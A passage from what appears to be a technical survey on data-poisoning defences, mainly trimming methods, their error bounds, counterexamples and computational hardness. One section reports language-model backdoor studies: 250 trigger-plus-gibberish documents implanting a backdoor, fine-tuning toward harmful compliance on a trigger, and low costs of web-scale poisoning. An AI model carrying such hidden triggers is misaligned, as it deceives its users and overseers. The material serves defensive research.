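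The attacker's budget should be counted in groups of sources that the attacker can take over at once. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point to sensors that share a supplier and its vulnerabilities, so in their case a group could be every device of one make. If 40% of the sensors in a plant run the same firmware, a budget of 5% is large enough only if nobody finds a flaw in that firmware.

Poisoning data from the open web may cost very little. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats in generative AI, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. That is around 40,000 images, at a small fraction of a cent each. Filtering makes the attack harder but not impractical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13%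 chance of ending up in a language model's training data. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. The defender should therefore set z by the number of poisoned points that survive collection and filtering, not the number the attacker plants.

### A fixed count or a fixed share

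The defender has to decide whether z should grow with the dataset. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the sources, z rises in proportion to n, and collecting more data does not lower the poisoned share. If the attacker can add only a fixed number of points, that share shrinks as n grows. *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* uses this for data sanitisation, observing that with a fixed z the poisoned points become sparser, and so easier to pick out, as n increases.

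A shrinking share does not weaken every kind of attack, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the model from about 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each dataset included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 of these documents, but none did when there were 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

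The experiment separates count from share well, since the number of poisoned samples stayed the same while the amount of clean data changed more than twentyfold. But it concerns backdoors, which Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, describes as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The clean data in such an experiment hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model learns little from it about what should follow the trigger, and adding more clean data does not contradict the poison. The survey that gives the $60 figure generalises the result into a rule that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters and the rate does not, but the evidence is too narrow to support that rule.

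In an availability attack, the poison and the clean data affect the same predictions, so the damage depends on the poisoned share of the data. One bad value within a permitted range can move the mean of seven numbers a thousand times as far as the mean of 7,000. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a controlled share ε of language models' training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law, Cεᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a. Both C and a changed with model size and training length, so the damage does not depend on the share alone.

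These runs alone don't show whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned points or their share of the data, because the two rise together when the amount of training data is fixed. Halder and colleagues start from the standard model of contamination, in which the expected training loss is (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poison. This loss depends on the poisoned share, ε, but not on the size of the dataset. They prove that if the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined, the damage from a small amount of poison generally grows with ε², so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. They attribute the fractional exponents they observed to rare, extreme examples in the data, which break the smoothness assumption.

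Newer fine-tuning experiments show that, even for attacks on chosen behaviour, there is no single rule for whether success depends on the number or the percentage of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an attack whose success depended on the percentage. Training sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with the same percentage of poison produced equally strong effects. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), both number and percentage mattered, and some clean data made the attack work better. The attack was meant to make a model reply in German to Michael. For one model, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough and 400 were not, but when the same model trained on 100,000 poisoned examples alone, it gave the German reply at most 4% of the time.

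Trimming is aimed at availability attacks, so it makes sense to derive z as a count from the attacker's access, then express it as a share of the dataset to judge how much damage is possible. The backdoor results are not a good reason for a defender with a web-scale dataset to set z to 250, because trimming is likely to be a poor defence against backdoors whatever the value of z.

### An assumption to vary

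Setting z from the attacker's budget assumes that the defender knows the fraction of poisoned points, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call unrealistic. They add that a wrong value harms the model whether or not an attack has taken place. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) made the same objection to a trimming-style defence for logistic regression in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. They called estimating the percentage of outliers "far from a trivial task" and warned that a wrong estimate does the most damage when there is no attack.

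The objection is decisive only against treating z as an estimate of p, since an attacker can hide the kink that iTrim looks for and can distort any other feature of the data by adding points. But z can instead be the number of poisoned points the defence is meant to withstand, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a stated load without predicting the traffic on a given day. The claim is then that the error stays within a stated bound if the attacker controls at most z points, and whether this is true does not depend on how many points the attacker actually inserted.

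This reply does not answer the second half of the objection. A defender who assumes 20% and faces no attack still discards a fifth of the data, and Müller and colleagues showed that discarding too much raises the test error. Switching to BayesClean, a defence proposed by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, removes the need to preset the number of discards, but someone must still fix its cut-offs in advance. The defender can at least measure how much accuracy a generous z loses, by training with and without trimming on older data from a trusted source and comparing the errors, and then decide whether the protection is worth that loss.

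The defender can also solve the problem for a range of budgets and see how much the estimate changes. On the seven numbers, the estimate drops from 4 to 2 as z goes from 0 to 2 and then stays between 1 and 3 until z = 5, so a defender unsure whether to plan for two, three or four bad points would get much the same model. With 5s in place of the 9s, the estimates for z = 0 to 5 are 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.25, 4.7 and 5, rising at every step. This shows that the result depends heavily on the assumed budget, though it doesn't show which points are bad, so the defender has good reason to find out where the data came from before using the model.

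## What the best subset guarantees about the model

Solving the trimming problem exactly gives the kept set with the lowest loss. The defender cares about something slightly different, which is how well the resulting model fits the clean data. Theorem 2 of Jagielski and colleagues connects the two. It assumes that z = p. Let θ* be the model that ordinary training would fit to the n − p clean points, let θ̂ be the model fitted to the best subset, and let α be the ratio of poisoned to clean points, which must be below 1. Then there are n − 2p clean points on which

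mean squared residual of θ̂ ≤ 1/(1 − α) × training loss of θ* on the clean data

The training loss is the mean squared residual plus any penalty on large weights. At α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25, so with 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned points, there are 800 clean points on which θ̂ has an average squared error of at most 1.25 times the clean loss.

### The proof

1. The clean set has n − p points. When z = p this is n − z, so the clean set is one of the sets the defender may choose. Paired with θ*, it has the clean training loss, and the optimum cannot have a higher one.
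2. The kept set has n − z points, and at most p of them are poisoned. It therefore contains at least n − z − p clean points. Call n − z − p of these D′.
3. Squared residuals are never negative, so their sum over D′ is at most their sum over the whole kept set.
4. Dividing each sum by its number of points, the mean over D′ is at most (n − z)/(n − z − p) times the mean over the kept set.
5. The penalty is not negative either, so the mean squared residual on the kept set is at most the optimum's loss, which by step 1 is at most the clean training loss.

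With z = p the factor in step 4 is (n − p)/(n − 2p), which equals 1/(1 − α).

Only step 1 needs z to be at least p, because if z were smaller, every permitted set would contain poison. The breakdown proof in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) also compares the number of good points with the size of the kept set. The estimate stays bounded with up to z bad points, because enough good points remain to fill the kept set. One more bad point means the kept set must include at least one, and the attacker can then move the estimate as far as they like.

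The proof makes no assumptions about the distribution of the clean data or the attacker's method, so it holds against an attacker who has seen the whole training set. The same steps work for any other non-negative loss.

### When z is larger than p

Jagielski and colleagues prove only the case z = p, but a defender who sets z from a budget will usually discard more points than the attacker inserted. The following derivation extends their proof to that case, for a model without a penalty.

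If z exceeds p, the clean set is too large to be the kept set, but the defender may choose the n − z clean points that θ* fits best. Their mean squared residual is no higher than that of the clean data as a whole, so step 1 still gives the same upper limit. The other steps do not change, and the factor is (n − z)/(n − z − p). For 1,200 points of which 200 are poisoned, it takes these values:

| z | Clean points covered by the bound | Factor |
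|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 300 | 700 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 600 | 1.33 |
| 600 | 400 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no bound |

When z + p is at least n, the theorem gives no guarantee, because the poisoned points can fill the kept set by themselves, as the two 9s did at z = 5.

Well below that limit the factor grows slowly, so a generous z weakens the worst-case guarantee only slightly. It can do more harm when there is no attack. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) reports that when least trimmed squares keeps about half of a clean normal sample, its efficiency is about 7% of the ordinary mean's, so the defender would need roughly 14 times as much data for the same precision.

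### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the clean points in the kept set. If all p poisoned points stay in, the defender has discarded z clean points, and the theorem does not limit the model's error on those points.

The guarantee also applies only to the global optimum, while practical algorithms may stop at a local one. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* gives error bounds for any local minimum, but it has to assume that the loss curves upwards steeply enough around the true parameters. With ridge or LASSO, the clean training loss includes the penalty, so the error can grow by more than the factor. Jagielski and colleagues know of no attack that exploits this.

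They nevertheless read the theorem informally as a bound on all the clean data, with a ratio of worst-case to best-case error of at most 1.25 when α is at most 20%. This assumes that, for small α, any model has about the same error on D′ as on the full clean set, whichever clean points D′ contains. That would be reasonable for a random subset, but the optimisation keeps the clean points that agree best with the other kept points, some of which may be poisoned.

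### Moving the poison from 9 to 5

Replacing the two 9s with 5s, which makes 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 the best subset for z = 2, breaks the informal reading.

| Method | Estimate | Mean squared error on 2, 3, 4 | Mean squared error on all clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the clean points | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| No defence | 2.86 | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| Trimming with z = 2 | 3.8 | 1.31 | 5.24 |

The theorem holds here, where α is 2/5, because the factor is 1.67 and the bound is 3.33, well above the error of 1.31 on the kept clean points. But the error on all the clean points is 5.24, more than two and a half times that of the clean fit and nearly twice that of the undefended mean. A better algorithm would not help, since this is already the best subset. Discarding 0 and 1 raises the mean of the clean points from 2 to 3, and the 5s raise the estimate to 3.8.

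The informal reading also fails when α is smaller than 0.4. Suppose the clean points are the whole numbers 0 to 9 and there are two poisoned points at 10, so α = 0.2. With z = 2, the best set consists of 2 to 9 and both 10s. Its sum of squares is 74.4, compared with 82.5 for the clean set. The estimate is 6.4, while the clean mean is 4.5. The error on all clean points is 1.44 times that of the clean fit, above the supposed limit of 1.25. Without any defence, the error would be only 1.10 times that of the clean fit.

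More data of the same kind does not help. If the defender receives a thousand copies of each of these twelve points and discards 2,000, the estimate is still 6.4. Diakonikolas and Gao (2026) note in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* that no method's error is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the dataset grows if a fixed share of the data may have corrupted features and responses.

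### An unlimited error on the discarded points

In regression, the attacker can make the error on the discarded clean points arbitrarily large. Suppose the model is y = wx, where x is 1 for members of a small group and 0 for everyone else. Eight clean points are non-members with a response of 0. Two are members with responses of 0.99 and 1.01, so the clean fit is w = 1. The attacker adds two members, each with a response of −9.

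With z = 2, the best kept set consists of the eight non-members and the two poisoned members, because w = −9 fits them perfectly, while the clean set has a sum of squares of 0.0002. The mean squared error on all ten clean points is then 20, compared with 5 for the undefended fit, w = −4. An attacker who used −900 instead of −9 would do far more damage. The theorem still holds, because the error on the kept clean points is zero.

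This does not contradict the high breakdown point of least trimmed squares. The breakdown formula assumes that any d points determine the d coefficients, but here a point with x = 0 carries no information about w. Features like x are common. Jagielski and colleagues turn each categorical variable into a set of 0/1 features, one per category, which increases the number of features in the warfarin data from 67 to 167.

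*Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) describes the general problem that a subset could have a lower loss than the clean one, yet produce a model with a large error on the clean data.

They also prove that, without assumptions about the clean data, no other method can do better in the worst case. In their construction, most points have two equal features, (a, a), and a response of a, so any two coefficients that sum to 1 fit them perfectly. A few clean points have the same response but the first feature multiplied by a large number κ, so only the coefficients 0 and 1 fit all the clean data. The attacker adds matching points with the second feature multiplied by κ instead. The defender cannot tell which of these two groups is clean, and any model they choose has a large error in at least one of the two cases. The error stays above a fixed constant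 however small the corrupted share is, because κ can grow as the share shrinks.

### Assumptions that cover all the clean data

For least squares, an assumption about the clean features is enough to extend the bound. The argument below is again a derivation, and it assumes that z is at least p and that there is no penalty. Let E be the sum of squared residuals of the clean fit θ* on the clean points.

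Both θ* and θ̂ have a sum of squared residuals of at most E on D′. By the triangle inequality, the squared differences between their predictions on D′ sum to at most 4E. Suppose that, for some γ > 0, any n − z − p clean points account for at least a share γ of the total squared change in predictions over all clean points whenever the coefficients change. The squared differences over all clean points then sum to at most 4E/γ. Because θ* is the least-squares fit to these points, the error of θ̂ on them is E plus that sum, which is at most (1 + 4/γ) times the error of θ*.

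For a mean, every prediction changes by the same amount, so γ = (n − z − p)/(n − p). At α = 0.2 and z = p, this gives γ = 0.8 and a factor of 6. This factor is much weaker than 1.25, but it covers every clean point. In the example with the small group, the predictions for the eight non-members do not depend on w, so γ is zero and there is no bound.

A defender can use this as a check. If a category has c clean members and z of them may be missing from the kept set, γ is at most 1 − z/c. If z is 97, as the average contribution to the warfarin data suggests, the bound guarantees nothing when any category has 97 or fewer clean patients.

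*Resilience* (2017) uses a related condition for estimating a mean, that every large subset of the clean data has a mean close to that of the whole. For regression, Klivans and colleagues assume hypercontractivity. In its simplest form, this requires that for every direction v,

E[(x·v)⁴] ≤ C² (E[(x·v)²])²

where E[ ] is the average over the clean distribution. The condition prevents a tiny share of clean points from accounting for most of the variation in any direction. For a feature that is 1 for a share q of the clean points and 0 for the rest, the two averages are both q, so C² must be at least 1/q. Their main theorem requires the corrupted share to be below a constant divided by C², so here it must be below a constant times q. In other words, the poison has to be rarer than the clean members of the group.

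Under this assumption, they show that a low error on the kept set does imply a low error on all the clean data, up to an excess of order √η, where η is the corrupted share. They also prove that no method can improve on √η using only this condition. For small α, the factor 1/(1 − α) exceeds 1 by roughly α, which is far less than √α. If α is 0.01, for example, √α is 0.1. The informal reading is therefore too optimistic for any defence in this setting, however small α is.

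*Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, 2026) bounds the error of trimmed regression for polynomial, exponential and other nonlinear models when an adversary has altered some of the sample. Earlier work on linear regression first filtered out points with extreme features, which the paper shows is unnecessary. But its bound holds only with high probability over the draw of the clean data, and it too requires assumptions about the distribution.

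### How far away the poison has to be

Trimming with z = p removes all the poison if the clean set has a lower loss than every other set of the same size. For the seven numbers with both poisoned points at v, the main competitor is 2, 3, 4, v, v, whose sum of squares is 2 + 1.2(v − 3)². Once v is above about 5.58, or about 2.5 standard deviations from the clean mean, this sum exceeds the clean set's 10 and the defender recovers the clean mean exactly.

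Just below it, the estimate reaches 4.03. No pair of poisoned values can push the estimate higher, and the error on all clean points never exceeds about 6.1, whereas both can grow without limit when the mean is undefended.

For regression, the required gap follows from comparing residuals. If the optimum with z = p contains a poisoned point, it leaves out at least one clean point, and the poisoned point's residual from θ̂ is no larger than the clean point's. Suppose the predictions of θ̂ and θ* differ by at most δ at both points. Then the poisoned point's residual from the clean fit can exceed the clean point's by at most 2δ. The optimum thus excludes every poisoned point if the smallest poisoned residual from the clean fit exceeds the largest clean one by more than 2δ. The 5s are 3 away from the clean mean and the furthest clean points are 2 away, a gap of 1. Since δ is 1.8, the gap would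 have to exceed 3.6 for this argument to apply. At a leverage point δ can be very large, so a poisoned point there may stay in the subset despite lying far from the clean fit.

The 5s already satisfy a weaker condition: they lie outside the range of the clean data. Berenguer-Rico, Johansen and Nielsen (2023), in *A model where the least trimmed squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, assume that the good points are normally distributed and that every outlier lies outside their range. In this model, least trimmed squares is the maximum likelihood estimator, and its error shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

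Klooster and Nielsen simulated such data with 20% outliers, all placed one standard deviation above the largest good value. The bias of least trimmed squares fell from 0.061 with 25 points to 0.001 with 400. The mean had a bias of 0.573 with 25 points. When the good data had heavier tails, the bias of least trimmed squares fell more slowly, from 0.079 to 0.024, even though the outliers were three units above the largest good value.

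The improvement with sample size depends on where the outliers are placed. The largest value in a normal sample gets larger as the sample grows, and the simulated outliers moved outwards with it. The numbers 0 to 9 have the same range however often they are repeated, so poison at 10 stays just outside that range and still works. An attacker has no reason to move the poison further out as the defender collects more data.

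## How hard the best subset is to find, and when it can be found exactly

The guarantees for trimming apply to the best subset, which is easy to find for a list of numbers. But for regression and classification, theorists have proved that no algorithm is both fast and exact on every dataset, unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

The conjecture concerns two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, so that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm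 for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones but need not be yes-or-no questions.

3-SAT is the best-known NP-complete problem. Its input is a set of l true-or-false variables, u₁ to u_l, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, "u₁ or not u₂ or u₃" is false only if u₁ is false, u₂ is true and u₃ is false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

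### Turning 3-SAT into a margin problem

Ding, Yang and Huang prove in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks* that trimming a support vector machine is NP-complete even in a very simple case. One class consists of a single point, the origin, and a flat boundary must separate it from all the kept points. The margin is then the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the kept points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For a formula with l variables and m clauses, they build a dataset with l + 1 features:

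1. For each i from 1 to l + 1, add the points eᵢ and −eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else.
2. For each clause j, add a point qⱼ. Its position i holds α if the clause contains uᵢ, −α if it contains "not uᵢ", and 0 if it contains neither. Its last position holds 3α. The constant α can be any number above 1/2.
3. Set z = l + 1 and ask whether some n − z of the n = 2(l + 1) + m points have a margin of 1/√(l + 1).

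The pairs force the defender to pick a truth value for each variable. If the kept set contained both eᵢ and −eᵢ, the origin would lie halfway between them, so there would be no margin. There are l + 1 pairs and l + 1 discards, so the defender has to discard one point from each pair and keep every clause point. Keeping eᵢ makes uᵢ true, and keeping −eᵢ makes it false.

The points left over from the pairs are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Their hull comes closest to the origin at their mean, t, which is 1/√(l + 1) away. Adding the clause points enlarges the hull, so it can only bring the hull closer. If the defender keeps e_{l+1}, the distance of qⱼ from the origin in the direction of t is

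α × (3 + true literals − false literals) / √(l + 1)

If one literal is true, this is 2α/√(l + 1), which exceeds t because α > 1/2, so the margin stays at its target. If no literal is true, it is zero, and the hull comes closer to the origin than t. If the defender keeps −e_{l+1} instead, the 3 becomes −3 and no clause point gets past the origin. The target margin is therefore achievable exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

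In an example with three variables, α = 1 and the single clause "u₁ or u₂ or u₃", the dataset has nine points, namely ±e₁ to ±e₄ and q = (1, 1, 1, 3). The defender discards four of them, and the target margin is 1/√4 = 0.5.

Suppose only u₁ is true. The kept points are e₁, −e₂, −e₃, e₄ and q, and t = (¼, −¼, −¼, ¼). Measured along t, the four unit vectors are each 0.5 from the origin and q is (1 − 1 − 1 + 3)/2 = 1 away, so the margin is 0.5. If all three variables are false, t is (−¼, −¼, −¼, ¼) and q is at right angles to it. The segment from t to q lies inside the hull and passes the origin at a distance of √(12 × 0.25/12.25), or 0.495, so the margin is at most 0.495. Of the 126 ways to discard four points, only seven give a margin of 0.5, one for each assignment that makes the clause true.

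No one knows a fast algorithm for 3-SAT that works on every long list of clauses. Writing down the dataset takes little time, so a fast algorithm for finding the best SVM subset would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The trimming problem is in NP, because checking a proposed kept set only takes ordinary SVM training. The proof holds even when most of the data is kept; for example, z is about a sixth of n when there are four clauses per variable. Ding and colleagues expect the soft-margin version to be harder still but do not prove it.

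### What the proof says about approximate solutions

A defender might settle for a (1 − ε)-approximation, whose margin is at least 1 − ε times the best one. A polynomial-time approximation scheme finds such a solution in polynomial time for any fixed ε, though the time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. A fully polynomial scheme takes time that is also polynomial in 1/ε. Ding and colleagues prove that the trimmed SVM has no fully polynomial scheme unless P = NP.

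The argument uses the gap between 0.5 and 0.495, which is about 1%. With α = 1 and l variables, this relative gap is roughly 1/(24(l + 1)), or only 0.04% for 100 variables. An algorithm with an ε below the gap could determine whether the clauses have a solution. Since 1/ε would need to grow only in proportion to l, a fully polynomial scheme would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

An algorithm that guarantees only 1% accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases once l is large, so the proof does not rule it out. The proof therefore does not support the stronger remark just before it, that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a (1 − ε)-approximation for any given ε between 0 and 1.

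On these datasets, a defender can easily get close to the best margin while ignoring the clauses. Suppose α = 1 and the defender picks any assignment, however many clauses it violates. The defender keeps the points that match the assignment, together with e_{l+1} and all the clause points, and chooses the direction with 1 or −1 in each of the first l positions, according to the assignment, and 4/3 in the last. The inner product of this direction with a kept point is 1 for each matching point, 4/3 for e_{l+1} and at least −3 + 4 = 1 for a clause point. Dividing by the direction's length gives a margin of at least 1/√(l + 16/9). For three variables this bound is 0.457, well short of the target of 0.5, but for 38 or more variables it is within 1% of the target.

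### Regression and principal components

Bernholt (2006) proved in *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* that least trimmed squares, least median of squares and several other robust estimators are computationally hard. He also constructed a dataset on which ltsReg, an R routine for least trimmed squares, has a probability below 0.0001 of finding the correct answer.

Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator*, studied how the running time depends on n when the number of coefficients d, including the constant, stays fixed. Their lower bounds rest on a different conjecture from P ≠ NP. It says that, in the worst case, deciding whether any d + 1 of n points in d dimensions lie on a common hyperplane takes on the order of nᵈ steps. (A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.)

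If that is true, finding a model whose trimmed loss is within any constant factor of the optimum takes at least on the order of z^(d−1) steps, or about 10¹⁸ with 100 discards and ten coefficients. Allowing a larger factor does not help. The dataset in the proof has a best loss close to zero when certain points line up and a far larger one when they do not, so even a crude approximation would distinguish the two cases. For exact solutions with a typical z, Mount and colleagues prove a bound of order nᵈ only for trimmed absolute residuals, though they conjecture one for squared residuals too.

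Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the flat subspace of a chosen dimension that lies closest to the data, measured by the sum of squared distances. *Refined Complexity of PCA with Outliers* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2019) studies the trimmed version, in which the user also chooses a fixed number of points to discard. It shows that if 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), no algorithm can get within a constant factor of the optimum in time f(d) × N^(o(d)) for any function f, where d is the dimension of the data and N is the size of the input. The exponent of N therefore has to grow at least in proportion to d.

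The number of features therefore matters more than the number of points. *The complexity of computing the MCD estimator* (2004) shows that, for the method that keeps the most compact cloud of points, finding the best subset takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed and is NP-hard if it can vary. The SVM proof also needs many features, one more than the number of variables in the formula.

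### Few features leave few subsets

With few features, most subsets cannot be optimal for any model. Take the one-dimensional example 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 9, with a penalty of 20 per discarded point. The best subset for a model θ is exactly the points within √20, about 4.47, of θ. This subset changes only when θ passes a number plus or minus 4.47, which happens at 12 places, so there are 13 intervals to check instead of 2⁷ = 128 subsets.

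The same reasoning works in regression. Each point gives two hyperplanes in the space of coefficients, one where its residual equals the threshold and one where it equals minus the threshold. When d is fixed, these 2n hyperplanes divide the space into on the order of nᵈ regions. The kept set is the same throughout a region, so one fit per region is enough to find the optimum.

For a fixed z, Mount and colleagues count differently. The points with the smallest residuals lie in a slab, the space between two parallel hyperplanes with the fitted model halfway between them. The slab can be adjusted without changing which points it selects until d + 1 points lie on its boundary, so there are at most 2^(d+1) × C(n, d + 1) kept sets to consider. For a straight line through 100 points, this is about 1.3 million, while there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to discard ten points. For 1,000 points, a computer fitting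 a million models a second would need the following times:

| Coefficients d | Kept sets to consider, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 22 minutes |
| 3 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 8 days |
| 5 | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2,800 years |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ years |

Their algorithm updates each fit from the previous one instead of starting from scratch. Moving to a neighbouring region changes the kept set by only one point, so the algorithm can update the few sums needed to fit a line, such as Σx and Σxy, in a constant number of steps. The whole sweep takes on the order of n² steps for a line and n^(d+1) steps for a model with three or more coefficients. Meng and colleagues know of no practical implementation for three or more coefficients.

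Finding a subset takes much less time if the defender accepts a slightly higher average loss and a slightly smaller kept set. Mount and colleagues then draw a random sample of the points and solve the problem exactly on it. For fixed tolerances and a fixed d, the time grows in proportion to n. But the sample size is a constant times (log n)/ε², where ε is at most a third of the share of points by which the kept set may shrink. If that share is 5%, 1/ε² is at least 3,600, so the method is worthwhile only on very large datasets with few features.

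### Branch and bound

Integer programming is optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the 0/1 variables that mark which points to keep. The standard method is branch and bound. The solver first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions, which makes it easier to solve and gives a lower bound on the optimal loss. It then picks a point and splits the problem in two, keeping the point in one branch and discarding it in the other, and repeats both steps within each branch. If a branch's lower bound is above the loss of the best complete solution found so far, the solver can drop the branch without examining its subsets. The splits form a search tree whose nodes are the relaxed problems.

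The trimmed objective multiplies each squared residual by a 0/1 variable, and this product is not convex once fractions are allowed. The big-M formulation removes the product by giving each response an adjustment aᵢ. Let vᵢ be 1 for a discarded point and 0 for a kept one. The problem is then:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − aᵢ − θ·xᵢ)², with |aᵢ| ≤ Mvᵢ, each vᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and Σ vᵢ ≤ z

A kept point must have aᵢ = 0, so its residual counts in full, while a discarded point's aᵢ can cancel its residual if the constant M is large enough.

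This formulation is weak because discarding a small fraction of a point allows a large adjustment to its residual. For the seven numbers with z = 2 and M = 10, one solution to the relaxed problem sets θ = 3 and discards 0.3 of the 0, 0.2 of the 1, 0.1 each of the 2 and the 4, and 0.6 of each 9. These fractions sum to 1.9, within the budget of two, and the adjustments cancel every residual. The lower bound is therefore zero, although the true optimum is 10.

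Branching raises the bound. The solver can search the example as follows:

1. Discard the first 9. The relaxed problem now has a bound of 1.5.
2. Discard the second 9 as well. This leaves 0 to 4, with a loss of 10, the first complete solution.
3. Go back and keep the second 9. The bound is 20.8, so the solver drops this branch.
4. Go back to the start and keep the first 9. The bound is 10.2, so the solver drops this branch too.

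The solver has proved that 10 is the optimum without fitting the other 20 subsets. On larger problems, it often has to make many decisions before it can rule out any subsets, because its starting bound is zero. Gómez and Neto show that this weakness extends beyond big-M to any formulation that makes each point's term convex separately, since its relaxation also has a bound of zero.

A smaller M would help. With M = 7, the smallest value that still allows the true solution, the relaxed bound at the start is 4.2. But choosing 7 requires knowing how far the 9s lie from the best fit. To be safe, M must be at least as large as the residual of any point the defender might discard, and the attacker chooses some of those points. The permitted range of the data therefore limits how small M can be.

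Branch and bound is useful even if it does not finish, because the gap limits how far the best loss found can be from the optimum. The gap is the difference between that loss and the lower bound, divided by that loss. With a gap of 1%, the loss found is at most 1/0.99 times the optimum. The error bound for the best subset then applies to the subset found, with its factor multiplied by 1/0.99, so 1.25 becomes 1.26. A gap of 15% raises it only to 1.47. If the objective includes a penalty for each discarded point, the gap applies to the total of squared error and penalty, and the squared error alone can be further from its optimum.

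A solver that stops early may also return a poor solution. For least median of squares, a related problem, Gómez and Neto cite experiments in which the integer-programming solutions had objective values up to 400 times worse than a heuristic's, unless the solver started from the heuristic's solution. A defender should therefore run a fast approximate method first and give its result to the exact solver as a starting point.

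### Tighter formulations

The perspective reformulation penalizes fractional discards more heavily. Expanding the squares in the objective produces terms in aᵢ², and the reformulation replaces a small multiple of each, δaᵢ², with δaᵢ²/vᵢ. Nothing changes for a discarded point, where vᵢ = 1. For a kept point, where vᵢ = 0, the division forces aᵢ to be zero, so M is no longer needed. For a point with vᵢ = 0.1, the new term is ten times as large as the one it replaces. Gómez and Neto developed this approach for least trimmed squares.

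The rest of the objective must remain convex after δaᵢ² is removed, and the ridge penalty makes this possible. In Meng and colleagues' version, δ shrinks to zero with the penalty, so the method helps little if a defender wants almost no regularisation.

Meng and colleagues combine the perspective reformulation with the hyperplane arrangement. They penalise each discarded point instead of fixing z, so a solution can be optimal only if every kept residual is within the threshold and every discarded one is at or beyond it. They add these conditions as constraints, which link the decisions about different points. In the example with a penalty of 20, keeping the 0 requires θ to be at most 4.47 and keeping a 9 requires it to be at least 4.53, so a solver can drop any branch that keeps both without comparing losses.

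These constraints do not improve the first relaxed bound, but they limit the size of the search. Each complete set of consistent decisions corresponds to a region of the arrangement, which has on the order of nᵈ regions. The solver makes at most 2n decisions to reach any region, and each decision can create one contradictory side branch. The search tree therefore has at most on the order of n^(d+1) nodes, compared with a worst case of order 2ⁿ for earlier integer-programming methods.

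The proof requires the solver to solve every relaxed problem exactly. Meng and colleagues also wrote their own solver, which saves time by solving the relaxed problems approximately, and they acknowledge that it therefore lacks the guarantee. In practice, both kinds of solver examined far fewer nodes than the theoretical limit. For a dataset with 86 points and seven features, the limit is around 10⁹ nodes, and the commercial solver Gurobi finished after about 15,000.

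*Coordinate Optimality Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Convex Programs with Indicators* (Xu, Fattahi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond squared loss. Its constraints compare the two choices for each 0/1 variable with everything else fixed and rule out the worse one. The resulting n^(d+1) limit also covers a robust form of logistic regression, so it applies to some classification problems. The standard big-M formulation can need exponentially many nodes for the same problems.

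### Running times on synthetic and real data

In their main result, on synthetic data with 5,000 points and 20 features, Meng and colleagues' solver reached a 1% gap in 49 seconds on average over ten datasets. No rival method reached that gap within an hour, and Gurobi with the perspective reformulation alone still had an average gap of about 19%. Earlier exact methods usually struggled above about 100 points.

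The outliers were much easier to find than poison would be. Meng and colleagues drew the features from a normal distribution and added large random errors to the responses of ten points, so the outliers had ordinary features and did not all pull the fit in the same direction. They also made up only 0.2% of the 5,000 points, compared with the 4% to 20% common in poisoning experiments.

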